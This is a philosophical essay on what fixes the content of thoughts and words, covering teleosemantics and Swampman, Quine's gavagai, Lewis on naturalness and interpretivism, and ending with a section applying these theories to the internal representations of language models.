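Lalor gives a similar example about a heart. Suppose a clot blocks one of Lalor's arteries, and at that moment an exact copy of Lalor appears and clutches its chest. Lalor's heart is failing to do what hearts were selected to do. The copy's heart has no such history, so on this view nothing is wrong with it. Many teleosemanticists apply the same reasoning to thoughts. They hold that content requires a standard of correctness, and that something with no history has none.

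The car example shows that looking like a gauge isn't enough to make something a gauge, but not that only history could be enough. The pointer makes no difference to what happens to the car, but the clot will kill the copy, which seems a good reason to say that something is wrong with it. In 1976 Christopher Boorse thought that if we discovered that lions had come into existence all at once by accident, we would still say that their organs have functions.

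### Is content like water?

Millikan, Neander and Papineau reply that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts have turned out to be, not of what we would *call* a thought. They compare it to chemistry's account of water. XYZ looks and tastes like water, but it doesn't refute the claim that water is H2O. Likewise, Swampman may seem to have thoughts without having them. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* calls the example "not even the start of an objection".

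Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water is unfair. Being H2O is what makes something water, because it explains how water behaves. Water also covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A brain state's ancestry doesn't explain how the state behaves now, since Swampman's states behave the same way without it.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, answers that the essence of a kind instead explains why certain features keep occurring together. Every copy of *Moby Dick* has the same words in the same order because they all descend from one original. Swallows, bats and dragonflies have sharp senses and can swoop because selection adapted each of them to catching insects in the air, not because they share a common ancestor. Papineau thinks that representation is a kind of this second sort. Animals that represent things can usually recognise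 them from many angles, and they adjust their responses through conditioning. Common ancestry can't fully explain these similarities, because eyes have evolved separately dozens of times, but similar selection pressures can.

This answers Schulte's objection as stated, but it leads to odd results elsewhere. Papineau says nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection has shaped it. On his view, a bat produced by lightning wouldn't count, even if it lived on moths. Most of us would probably say it was an aerial insectivore with an unusual origin. The history of selection explains why there are so many aerial insectivores, but it doesn't follow that an animal needs that history to be one. Papineau also concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

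Millikan's version appeals to the human species, which biologists often define by descent. Swampman isn't human on this definition, so we can't assume that generalisations about humans apply to him. Shea replies that if Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall as humans do, because generalisations about falling don't depend on ancestry. Millikan still has to show that generalisations about thoughts depend on ancestry.

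Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, thinks Swampman is better understood as an illustration of how scientists reason about representation than as a specimen. If so, it doesn't matter that he isn't real. A neuroscientist who wanted to know how he picks up a cup would presumably study his eyes, brain and hand, not his ancestors. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, avoids the complaint that Swampman is fictional by making a similar argument that relies only on real organisms.

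### Would it hurt?

If Swampman stubbed his toe, he would shout and hold his foot, and it is hard to believe that he would feel nothing. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that experience is a form of representation and that representation depends on history. If feeling pain in a toe involves representing damage there, and Swampman feels it, then he represents something before he has any relevant history. Dretske held both views, and accepted that Swampman wouldn't have any experiences.

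Michael Tye avoided this conclusion by holding that sensory states represent whatever they would vary with in the best conditions. Lalor objects that this leaves their content unsettled. A state might vary with cracks in one environment and with shadows in another, and Tye can't say which environment is best for Swampman without appealing to something like a function.

Others separate the question of content from the question of consciousness. Lalor says that the theory concerns what Swampman's states are about, not whether he feels anything. Shea allows that a swamp human might have contentful conscious thoughts from the start, and applies the historical theory only to simpler, unconscious states. Both replies are consistent, but Shea's makes a large concession. If consciousness can provide content without history, then history isn't necessary for content in general. The historical theory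 also wouldn't apply to the thoughts that most people want to grant Swampman, because those are conscious.

### The first few minutes

Davidson said in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history. How much time he needs depends on the theory. Lalor says that Millikan and Neander think Swampman can't learn in the proper sense, because learning has to start from abilities that evolution has given a function, so on their view he could live among us for fifty years without having a thought.

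Shea's theory is less severe, because learning and survival can stabilise an outcome without evolution. Shea compares two machines formed by accident. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If another accident turns Catcher into Misser and the next object bounces off, Shea thinks the machine's present abilities cannot determine whether it has failed to catch the object or succeeded in missing it. If catching objects has already helped to keep the machine going, or feedback has trained it to catch them, it has failed.

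Lalor thinks a single act may be enough to give brain states content. Swampman waves his hand at a fly and follows it with his eyes. He would stop if the fly weren't there, so what he sees gives him a reason to keep waving. This feedback helps sustain the brain states that guide his hand, and so they come to be about the fly. Lalor compares him to somebody who rides a bicycle perfectly on the first attempt, whom we would still describe as riding despite their lack of practice.

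These proposals make the historical view much easier to accept, because Swampman's thoughts about flies would be empty for only a moment. His apparent memories of Davidson's childhood would still be false or empty, but that seems right, since he wasn't there. But Lalor's version may make content too easy to acquire. If one wave at a fly settles what a state is about, it is unclear why the state would be about flies rather than small dark moving things.

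### Nearby worlds instead of a past

Jesse Prinz tried to replace part of this history with counterfactuals. In his theory, a concept is about Xs if an X was the first thing that caused it and Xs would cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the thinker has it.

Swampman meets the first condition, because cows would cause his COW as reliably as they cause ours. But XYZ would also cause WATER in nearby worlds where it fills the lakes, so Prinz needs the second condition to exclude XYZ. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, points out that this condition brings back the problem of Swampman, who fails it because nothing has ever caused his concepts.

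Artiga also doubts that Prinz's theory gives the right contents for people with an ordinary past. Suppose that a freak road accident damaged John's sight in childhood, and he now applies one concept to both oranges and tangerines. An orange happened to cause the concept first. In nearby worlds the accident didn't happen, and only oranges cause the concept. Prinz's theory implies that the concept is about oranges, though it seems to be about both fruits. Prinz could say that John has a different concept in those worlds, but he can't use a difference in content to show this, because the theory is supposed to explain content.

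The first cause can also have too much influence. If you first applied a concept to a caiman and have applied it to crocodiles ever since, then on Prinz's theory you have been wrong about every crocodile. Prinz suggests that you acquired a new concept at some point, but then we need to know when. If it was at the first crocodile, any mistake could count as the start of a new concept, and nobody would ever misapply a concept. If it was at the hundredth, you were wrong to apply the old concept to the ninety-ninth but right to apply the new one to the next. A gradual change would be more plausible, but a theory based on first causes can't easily allow for one.

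### Functions without a past

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, keeps the idea that content depends on functions but defines functions without reference to history. On Nanay's account, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism survive and reproduce in possible worlds relatively close to ours. Swampman's heart therefore has the function of pumping blood, even if a clot stops it. A mental state represents something if carrying information about that thing would help the organism in the same way.

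Nanay also argues that the historical account is circular. On this account, your heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, but we usually decide what counts as a heart by its function. A defender of the account can reply that Millikan groups hearts together as copies of earlier ones, whatever they now do.

Nanay's account has to exclude far-fetched benefits. If wiggling your ears killed every approaching predator, it would help you, but killing predators isn't the function of your ears. Nanay says the world where this happens isn't close enough to ours, and that what counts as close enough depends on what we are trying to explain. Content would then depend on our interests, an objection Putnam also raised to Fodor's use of causes. Shea adds that what would help an organism depends on its surroundings. Without history, we have no principled way to say which surroundings count.

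Even if these problems have solutions, this theory can't explain how Swampman could think about cows, because Nanay limits it, like his version of success semantics, to the states that guide our movements.

### As if something had optimised it

Abram Demski, who came to teleosemantics through AI safety work, holds that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. In an earlier post, *Teleosemantics!*, Demski uses this idea to explain why a map is about a territory rather than the reverse. The two carry the same amount of information about each other, but the mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory.

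Nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts, so this version seems to deny that he has any. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if a process such as selection or design made it good at something. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict a lot about it by supposing that it is good at something, however it arose. We can predict what Swampman will do by supposing that his thoughts fit the world, so they have content in the structural sense.

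But somewhere in the universe, randomly moving gas particles may briefly spell out "1+1=2". The supposition that this gas expresses a truth fits it very well, so the gas would also mean something in the structural sense. Demski treats this as a choice between accepting meaning in both cases and requiring a history, which would rule out meaning in both, at least at first.

James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, thinks we can distinguish Swampman from the gas because Swampman has mechanisms that produce inner states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. This seems a better distinction than Demski's, though Diacoumis admits that on such a view it may be hard to determine which content a state has when several fit the way the system uses it.

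Demski's structural version has the same problem in Lalor's spaceship case. We can predict Swampman's behaviour equally well by supposing that his concept WATER is optimised to reflect H2O or XYZ. Demski also suggests a historical answer, on which Swampman's own brain soon begins to optimise his thoughts as he looks around. If the ship lands on Earth and he starts drinking from the lakes, his brain will adjust his thoughts to H2O, even though he would have noticed no difference if he had landed on Twin Earth instead.

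## What could decide between meanings that fit the use equally well?

Swampman's thoughts about water could become definite once his ship landed somewhere, but Quine argued that some rival meanings fit everything a speaker does, wherever the speaker is.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and grue emeralds

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". To test this guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.

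These answers fit "undetached rabbit part" as well as "rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also its ears and feet. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that the word refers to the whole animal. Quine replied that this assumes we have already translated "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", then yes is also the right answer about parts. If the speaker sees two rabbits and reports two gavagais, we can also translate the word for "two" as "belonging to two rabbits". Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to devise tests that such adjustments could not get around, while Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway think we can always adjust again.

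Stranger translations are possible too. Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* suggests that we could take the name "Tabitha" to stand for the whole cosmos minus the cat it usually names. If we also take "is asleep" to be true of the cosmos minus any one sleeping thing, "Tabitha is asleep" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

Nelson Goodman's example from 1954 is the property *grue*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If that time is the end of this year, every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, and so is every leaf the farmer has called "green". The farmer's past use of the word therefore fits both properties.

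It is easier to rule out grue as the meaning of "green" than rabbit parts as the meaning of "Gavagai". Next spring the farmer will call new leaves "green", and those leaves won't be grue. If dispositions count, the farmer's disposition to do this counts against grue even before it is tested, although a sceptic can still say that the farmer will be making a mistake. But future use won't decide between "rabbit" and "rabbit part", because the two translations agree about when to say "Gavagai". *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) describes Quine's rival schemes as having no significant effect on which sentences count as true.

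### Are some properties easier to mean?

Putnam argued that if an interpretation only has to make our theories true, almost any consistent theory has countless interpretations. He added that we can't narrow them down by stating a further requirement, because the words we state it in will need interpreting too. In *New Work*, Lewis agreed that we can't create the missing requirement by stating it, but concluded that it must hold whether or not we state it, and that it comes from the things we refer to. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities, and natural properties are better candidates for what our words mean. For Lewis, the right interpretation is the one that best combines naturalness with fit with our use.

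Green things resemble each other in colour. Grue things don't, since those that someone sees before the end of this year are green and the rest are blue. "Green" therefore means *green*. For Lewis, naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, so green is more natural than grue even for someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" and, as Goodman pointed out, would need a date to define "green". Lewis didn't invent naturalness to solve this problem, since he needed it anyway to explain what makes something a law of nature.

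Lewis's theory also seems to favour rabbits. He compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Where Bruce ends, the density and chemistry of the matter change abruptly, but nothing marks the edge of the chunk. A rabbit also has a clear boundary, while little marks where the upper half of its ear stops and the lower half begins. Quine's linguist relies on a similar idea, assuming that short words are likely to refer to "an enduring and relatively homogeneous object" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). Quine thought this was only the linguist's working rule, whereas for Lewis a rule of this kind is part of what makes a word refer to anything.

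The farmer means addition rather than quus because quus is, in Lewis's phrase, "worse by a disjunction". This is supposed to hold even for sums so long that the farmer has no disposition to answer them. If nothing about the farmer favours either function, the farmer means addition by default. We could mean quus, but only through deliberate effort, perhaps by announcing that we were going to tease some philosophers.

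The same approach may help with the pupil who never carries. Addition without carrying fits the pupil's answers better, but the pupil might still mean addition if addition is sufficiently more natural. Without a rule for weighing fit against naturalness, we can't tell when a habit stops being a mistake and shows that the pupil means something else. Whether Lewis held this theory is also disputed. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, reports Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that the usual reading of Lewis is a misinterpretation.

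### Is addition a natural function?

Boghossian doubts that naturalness can solve the problem about addition. If "natural" just means whatever makes us mean addition rather than quus, the theory only names the solution. He compares this to explaining how knowledge differs from a lucky true belief by calling the difference "q". If we define naturalness by its role in similarity and laws of nature, the theory is substantive when applied to green, but he sees no obvious reason why the same notion should apply to mathematical functions.

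The disjunction in the definition of quus doesn't settle whether someone means quus or addition, because a person who started with "quus" would need a disjunction to define addition, just as Goodman's speaker needs one to define "green". Lewis can reply that green things really are alike, whatever words we use, but it is harder to say what would make sums really alike.

One possible answer is that addition obeys simple laws that quus breaks. When we add 50, 10 and 1, we get 61 however we group them. With quus, 50 and 10 give 60, and 60 and 1 give 5, because 60 is too large. But if we start with 10 and 1, we get 11, and 50 and 11 give 61. The sceptic could instead choose a function that stops rising once it reaches some enormous number. Grouping doesn't affect that function's result, but the function breaks other laws, such as the law that adding one always gives a larger number. This seems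 a fair reason to call addition more natural, and it doesn't depend on what anyone means. We would still need an argument that addition is natural in the same way as green.

Another objection concerns how we know what we mean. The farmer can tell that 125 fits what "+" meant yesterday without inferring it, let alone by comparing functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we normally take people's word for what they mean but not for how the world is structured. If that structure helps to fix meaning, it is unclear why speakers should have this authority.

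Lewis could borrow Davidson's reply about Oscar and say that whatever fixes the meaning of "+" also fixes the content of the farmer's report "I mean addition". This explains why such reports are usually right, but perhaps not why we feel justified in answering 125. Carla Merino-Rajme objects that facts about naturalness can't guide us, because we have no access to them when we decide what to say. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, accepts this for words, which we use deliberately, but not for the contents of thoughts. We need thoughts with content to do anything deliberately, so we can't always be guided in having those thoughts.

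### The interpretation that makes most sense of us

Lewis also asked what would make an interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires correct. Explaining what the person does isn't enough. Suppose the universe could be one of two ways, and the farmer would see the same things and milk the same cow in both. Everything the farmer never sees is pleasant in one and horrible in the other. We might sensibly interpret the farmer as giving the pleasant universe a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the horrible one a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10. The expected value of milking the cow is then 9 − 1 = 8.

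If we exchange the two pairs of numbers, the farmer thinks the horrible universe is likely and also wants it. The expected value is still 8, so this interpretation explains the milking just as well. To exclude it, Lewis required interpreters to be charitable, which means attributing attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the farmer's life. A charitable interpreter can still say that the farmer made a mistake, because someone who sees a horse's outline behind a hedge at dusk may reasonably think it is a cow.

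*Interpretivism* is the view that our thoughts have whatever contents the best interpretation gives them, whether or not anyone carries out that interpretation. Williams holds in *Normative Reference Magnets* that the best interpretation makes us out to be as responsive to good reasons as possible, given our experiences and our dispositions to act. It should not, for example, give us a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

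This gives Williams another way to exclude grue. Someone who has examined 500 emeralds and found them all green has good reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but arguably no good reason to believe that they are all grue. The person is therefore more reasonable if their word means *green*. On this account, naturalness matters only when we use a concept to generalise from experience. If a philosopher has the concept GRUE but refuses to generalise with it, the account gives no reason to interpret that concept as meaning *green* instead. The argument depends on an assumption about what counts as a good reason. Some Bayesians would say that expecting emeralds to be grue is just as rational if one starts with suitable beliefs.

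The approach may also rule out a meaning of COW that includes mechanical cows. The farmer expects cows to have calves because earlier cows did. That generalisation is sensible for cows but not for things that merely pass for cows, so the farmer is more reasonable if COW is about cows. This holds even if the farmer couldn't tell a good enough machine from a real cow.

### Moral Twin Earth

Williams's main example is the concept of moral wrongness. The people of Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible. The people of Kantopia blame anyone who acts on a principle that they couldn't will everyone to follow. Someone from Utilitas says killing an innocent person to save many lives isn't wrong, and someone from Kantopia says it is. They seem to be disagreeing about the same topic. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed such cases in the early 1990s under the name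 Moral Twin Earth.

In Putnam's story, different liquids give the twins different concepts. If different kinds of act likewise gave the two communities different concepts, both speakers could be right, and they would not be disagreeing. Causal theories make this result hard to avoid, because a different property regulates the use of "wrong" in each place.

Williams instead starts from what the two concepts do. In both communities, judging that an act is wrong makes people blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging that it isn't wrong stops them. Suppose that Kantopia has the correct moral theory. Sally, a utilitarian, thinks that Harry did wrong by cheating in an exam, and blames him. If her concept were about failing to maximise pleasure, her judgement wouldn't give her a good reason to blame him, because on the correct theory that isn't a good reason to blame anyone. If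 it were about deceiving people for personal gain, which is always wrong on this theory, she would have a good reason to blame him for cheating. But her judgement that his tactical voting doesn't fall under the concept wouldn't be a good reason not to blame him for it, since he might have done wrong in some other way. Only *wrong* makes sense of both what she blames and what she doesn't. Sally's utilitarianism is therefore a false belief about wrongness, not a true belief about something else.

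Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson tried to use naturalness alone to explain how communities with different moral views can share a topic. They argued that wrongness is highly natural because it is basic to moral theory. Williams replies with a community of egoists, who think an act is wrong if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. Serving one's interests may be just as basic to economics, so it would be equally natural by this standard, and it fits what the egoists say much better than wrongness does. Their word "wrong" would then be about self-interest, and they would not be disagreeing with us about morality.

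Williams's argument has exceptions. Suzy, unlike Sally, has no moral theory. She moves straight from "this didn't maximise pleasure" to "this is wrong", and nothing could change that. No interpretation makes all her habits reasonable, and Williams accepts that her concept may not definitely be about wrongness. Another difficult case is someone whose moral code condemns mercy. It isn't obvious that blaming people for kindness could ever be a response to good reasons, whatever we take the concept to be about.

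*A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements* (Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, 2020) argues that people share a topic because their thoughts are linked. Suppose one person praises the composer Ruth Crawford Seeger, another disagrees, and a third, who knows almost nothing about her, asks who she is. All three are talking about her because their remarks belong to one conversation. On this view, the content of their concept is whatever would best serve the main purposes of the practice that links them. This works well for two lawyers arguing about defamation in the same court, but less well for Utilitas and Kantopia if the two communities have never met, since no conversation connects their concepts.

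Interpretivism relies on substantial assumptions to get these results. Williams assumes that experiences and actions already have content, and says that a full explanation of content would require a separate theory of how they get it. If the farmer's experience of the field already represents a cow, much of our original question remains open. Interpretivism also relies on facts about good reasons, which naturalists would have to explain in other terms.

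### Two people and one cow

Causal theories struggled to explain why COW is about the cow rather than a pattern on the farmer's retina. Davidson proposed adding a second person, an idea he called *triangulation*. Suppose the farmer and a vet both see the cow, and each also notices how the other responds. Neither person's retina plays a part in the other's response. If we trace both responses back, the first cause they share is the cow.

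*Pursuit of Truth* describes a similar suggestion that Davidson made to Quine at a conference in 1986. Davidson wanted to locate the stimulus for a word in the nearest shared cause of two people's behaviour. Quine preferred to keep it at each person's nerve endings, because he wanted to know how we get from the triggering of our senses to science.

The nearest shared cause can be the wrong thing. If the farmer and the vet watch a cow on the same screen, their nearest shared cause is the picture, not the cow. Even when triangulation picks out the right animal, it doesn't pick out a property. The animal in the field is a cow, a brown cow and a thing that looks like a cow, so both people are responding to something that has all three properties.

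Triangulation can't rule out a lookalike that both people confuse with the target. If both of them take the horse behind the hedge for a cow, the nearest shared cause is a horse, and neither will correct the other. A mechanical cow that would fool them both raises the same problem. If the vet stands closer and says "horse", they will disagree, which shows that somebody is wrong, but we can't tell who from the causes alone. We side with the vet because the vet can see that it is a horse, and this assumes that we know what the vet's word means.

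According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudine Verheggen argues that thoughts have standards of correctness only for someone who is aware that they could be mistaken, and that this awareness has to come from talking with another person about a shared world. The two people therefore already have thoughts and a language when they triangulate. She thinks triangulation is a condition that any thinker has to meet, and that it can't explain content in terms of something simpler.

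The objection about shared mistakes is less damaging here, because Verheggen doesn't expect causes to select the content. But triangulation then no longer explains why COW is about cows rather than *cow or horse at dusk*. Frogs and rats also couldn't have thoughts by this standard, since they can't talk to anyone.

### Accepting indeterminacy

Quine himself denied that there is a fact about whether "gavagai" means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*. Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence. Physicists can't prove that their theory is the only one that fits the data, but we don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Even if we accepted a complete theory of physics, we could still translate "gavagai" either way, so the facts we had accepted wouldn't include one about its meaning.

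This reply depends on Quine's view of which facts could matter. *Pursuit of Truth* argues that we learn language from other people's observable behaviour and their corrections of ours, so there can't be anything more to its meaning. Even if we learn only from this evidence, causes, selected functions or naturalness could still help fix the content of what we have learned.

Accepting indeterminacy makes little difference in practice. *Pursuit of Truth* says that translation manuals can be better or worse, according to how smoothly they let us talk to people, without one being uniquely right. If someone asks a visitor for two gavagais, the visitor will bring two rabbits under either translation. The content is therefore determinate enough to explain success and failure, as Shea requires. By contrast, a manual that translated "cow" as "cow or horse at dusk" could lead a visitor who was asked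 for a cow to bring a horse.

If nothing decides between the translations of "gavagai", nothing decides whether our own word "rabbit" is about rabbits. Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock find this unacceptable, since we seem to know what we mean in a way that no translator does. If Quine is right, Soames can't accept as true even his ordinary belief that his son Brian often referred affectionately to a pet rabbit called Bigwig. Quine was prepared to accept such results. If speech dispositions leave some cases undecided, he wrote, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning". But even to explain the problem, we have to use "rabbit" and "rabbit part" for different things, and it is hard to see how we can do that if nothing determines what the words are about.

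Dennett thinks that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict by attributing beliefs, and that if two attributions predict equally well, there may be no deeper fact about which is right. He describes a drinks machine, built for American quarters, that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size. If the machine is moved to Panama, whether it makes a mistake when it accepts the coin depends on what people there use it for, and nothing inside the machine could settle the question. We might accept this about the machine, and perhaps about the frog, but Dennett claims that our own thoughts differ from such cases only in degree. One interpretation will usually predict what we do far better than its rivals, but when two predict it equally well, we can't decide between them by looking inward.

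### Taking meaning as basic

Boghossian agrees with Quine that the facts usually offered don't determine what we mean, at least in arithmetic, but concludes that there are other facts. No fact about our dispositions, brains, surroundings or community determines whether we mean addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for anyone to add. If we definitely mean addition, some other fact must make that true.

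Boghossian supports this with an argument about who could mean quus. Suppose now that quus differs from addition only for numbers too large for us to handle, and that anyone whose dispositions fit addition thereby means addition. Someone who meant quus would then need different dispositions, and these could differ only for numbers we can handle. But quus and addition give the same answers for those numbers, so a person could mean quus only by being disposed to give answers that are wrong for quus, which is absurd. It follows that no human being could mean quus by a basic, undefined symbol, and Boghossian thinks this needs explaining. Lewis could accept the conclusion and explain it by the naturalness of addition. The dispute would then again be about whether functions can be natural.

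Boghossian doesn't think the problem is obviously limited to arithmetic. There are only finitely many dogs, but "dog" is also true of every possible dog and false of every possible thing that isn't one. A theory of meaning has to account for these possible cases as well as the actual ones.

If he is right, two people could share all the same dispositions, surroundings and history, and one could mean addition while the other meant quus. Many philosophers reject this because they assume that the physical facts fix all the facts about thought. Boghossian replies that this assumption needs an argument, since reflecting on the concept of content doesn't establish it. But we would also have to explain what difference the extra fact about meaning makes, since the two people would say and do the same things.

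Barry Stroud also treats meaning as irreducible, but he claims only that we can't explain it "from outside", to someone who doesn't already understand what it is to mean something. Kripke called a similar proposal desperate because it leaves the state of meaning addition mysterious. He also asked how any finite state could rule out every function like quus. John McDowell answers that to ask this is to assume that meaning is a sign in the mind that still needs interpreting. If every sign needed an interpretation, the interpretation would need one too, and so on without end. So understanding "+" can't depend on interpreting it.

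McDowell seems right to criticize the idea that we consult an inner instruction before each sum. But we can still ask what makes 125 the correct answer for this farmer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of a similar reply by Stroud. Those who take meaning as basic can say that applying COW to the horse behind the hedge was a mistake, because COW means *cow*. But they can't say what would have had to be different about the farmer for COW to mean *cow or horse at dusk*.

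## What do these theories say about language models and trained networks?

We can record the history of an artificial neural network much more completely than that of a farmer's brain or the farmer's ancestors. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training changes these strengths in small steps to improve a score. A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its developers can store the text and the scores, copy the network, and alter any part of it to see what happens.

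We can ask what a network's internal states represent, if anything, without deciding whether it has a mind. For example, some neurons in our visual system probably represent edges, though nobody thinks they understand edges.

### Reading a network from both ends

Chalmers divides theories of content into those that rely on information and those that rely on use, and he points out that researchers already study networks in both ways.

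An information theory needs a correlation between an internal state and something in the world. To find one, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activity whether, for example, a picture contains a cat. To train it, they must already know which pictures contain cats. This is easy for pictures of cats or positions in a board game, but much harder for most of what people write about. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that it affects what the network does.

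According to a use theory, a state's content depends on what the state leads to, so researchers change the state and look at the output. Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that they had changed something like a belief. But a prompt about a tower in Rome didn't lead the model to mention the Eiffel Tower, so the change may have been narrower than a change of belief.

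Evidence about what activates a feature and evidence about its effects can support each other. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified this feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges can activate the feature too, which brings back the disjunction problem. Another feature was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers doubts that this feature has to be about flattery, since a person can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.

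In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that some states of language models meet conditions of both kinds and so count as representations, but leaves open whether those states represent the world or only features of text.

### Do a model's words inherit their reference?

One argument that a model's words refer to nothing is that the model has only received strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that these strings have histories. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence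 in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone.

The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model that learned from the same sentence also belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the ordinary way models converse counts in favour of including them in the community, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

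This approach can distinguish between models that no test of the models themselves could tell apart. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth train identical models on texts that match letter for letter. The two models will have the same connections and give the same answers, but one will use "water" for H2O and the other for XYZ.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If the necessary intention is to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case is a good answer, since he would then have referred to Gödel. It is less clear whether his case answers the objection if a speaker only has to intend to use the name as other people do, because Luke presumably intends that, and it is controversial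 whether a model intends anything.

Inheriting the reference of individual words may also not be enough to produce a meaningful sentence. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a program that picks single words at random, according to how common they are in its texts. Each word might inherit its reference from those texts, but a series of these words would form a sentence only by accident.

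Even if a model's words refer to things, we can infer little from this about whether its internal states do. A photocopier can copy a sentence about Peano without having any internal state that is about him.

### What does training select for?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's internal states are about the world. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

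They think models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the texts. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, but we can think about it because of what others have told us. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's score for predicting text depends only on the text.

Their main argument therefore concerns the next stage, in which developers usually train the model further on human preferences. In a simplified version, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The argument is that training strengthens states that carry information about the world because they help to produce such answers. These states so acquire the function of tracking the facts, and can have it even if the model often gets the facts wrong.

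Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that this makes too much depend on a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are already impressive before this further training, so it would be odd if the training determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right to answer that content and impressive performance are separate matters, since quite simple organisms can have states with content.

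The judges are a more serious problem. They reward what they believe to be true, just as Henry would smile at a child who called a papier-mâché front a barn. When the judges share a false belief, a model that tracked their beliefs would earn more reward than one that tracked the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that this kind of training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

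Some training depends less on people's opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robots whose networks learn from images, language and movements together, so that training favours states that help the robot complete tasks. Giving a language model a body isn't enough to train it this way. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model divided instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model.

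On this theory, as on other historical theories, identical systems can have different contents. Suppose that a model learns only to predict text but by coincidence ends up with the same connections as a model that has also learned from human preferences. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, if a state in the second model owes its content to those preferences, the corresponding state in the first model lacks that content.

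### Tracking the world or tracking the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so keeping track of the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Researchers found activity in it that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed this activity as if a piece had been flipped, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

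This shows that the network uses the information. It is weaker evidence that the information is about a board, because the list of moves determines where every piece is. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated fact about the list, and the two match in every legal game.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) discusses a similar difficulty for theories that compare representations to maps. In some models, the words for similar colours produce similar activity, so the activity partly matches the similarities among the colours. But people also use those words in similar ways. The model may rely only on the match with how people use the words, and the match with the colours may be a side effect.

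Text and the visible world seem to share a good deal of structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that matched ten categories of picture with their names using only the patterns of similarity within each set. It classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that captured the structure of text would therefore also match some of the structure of the world.

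Williams asks us to imagine that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" then gives a false answer but still predicts what people would write. Williams thinks this answer is a success if the model has only learned to predict text, because training favoured probable words whether or not they were true, but a failure if it has also learned from judgements of accuracy.

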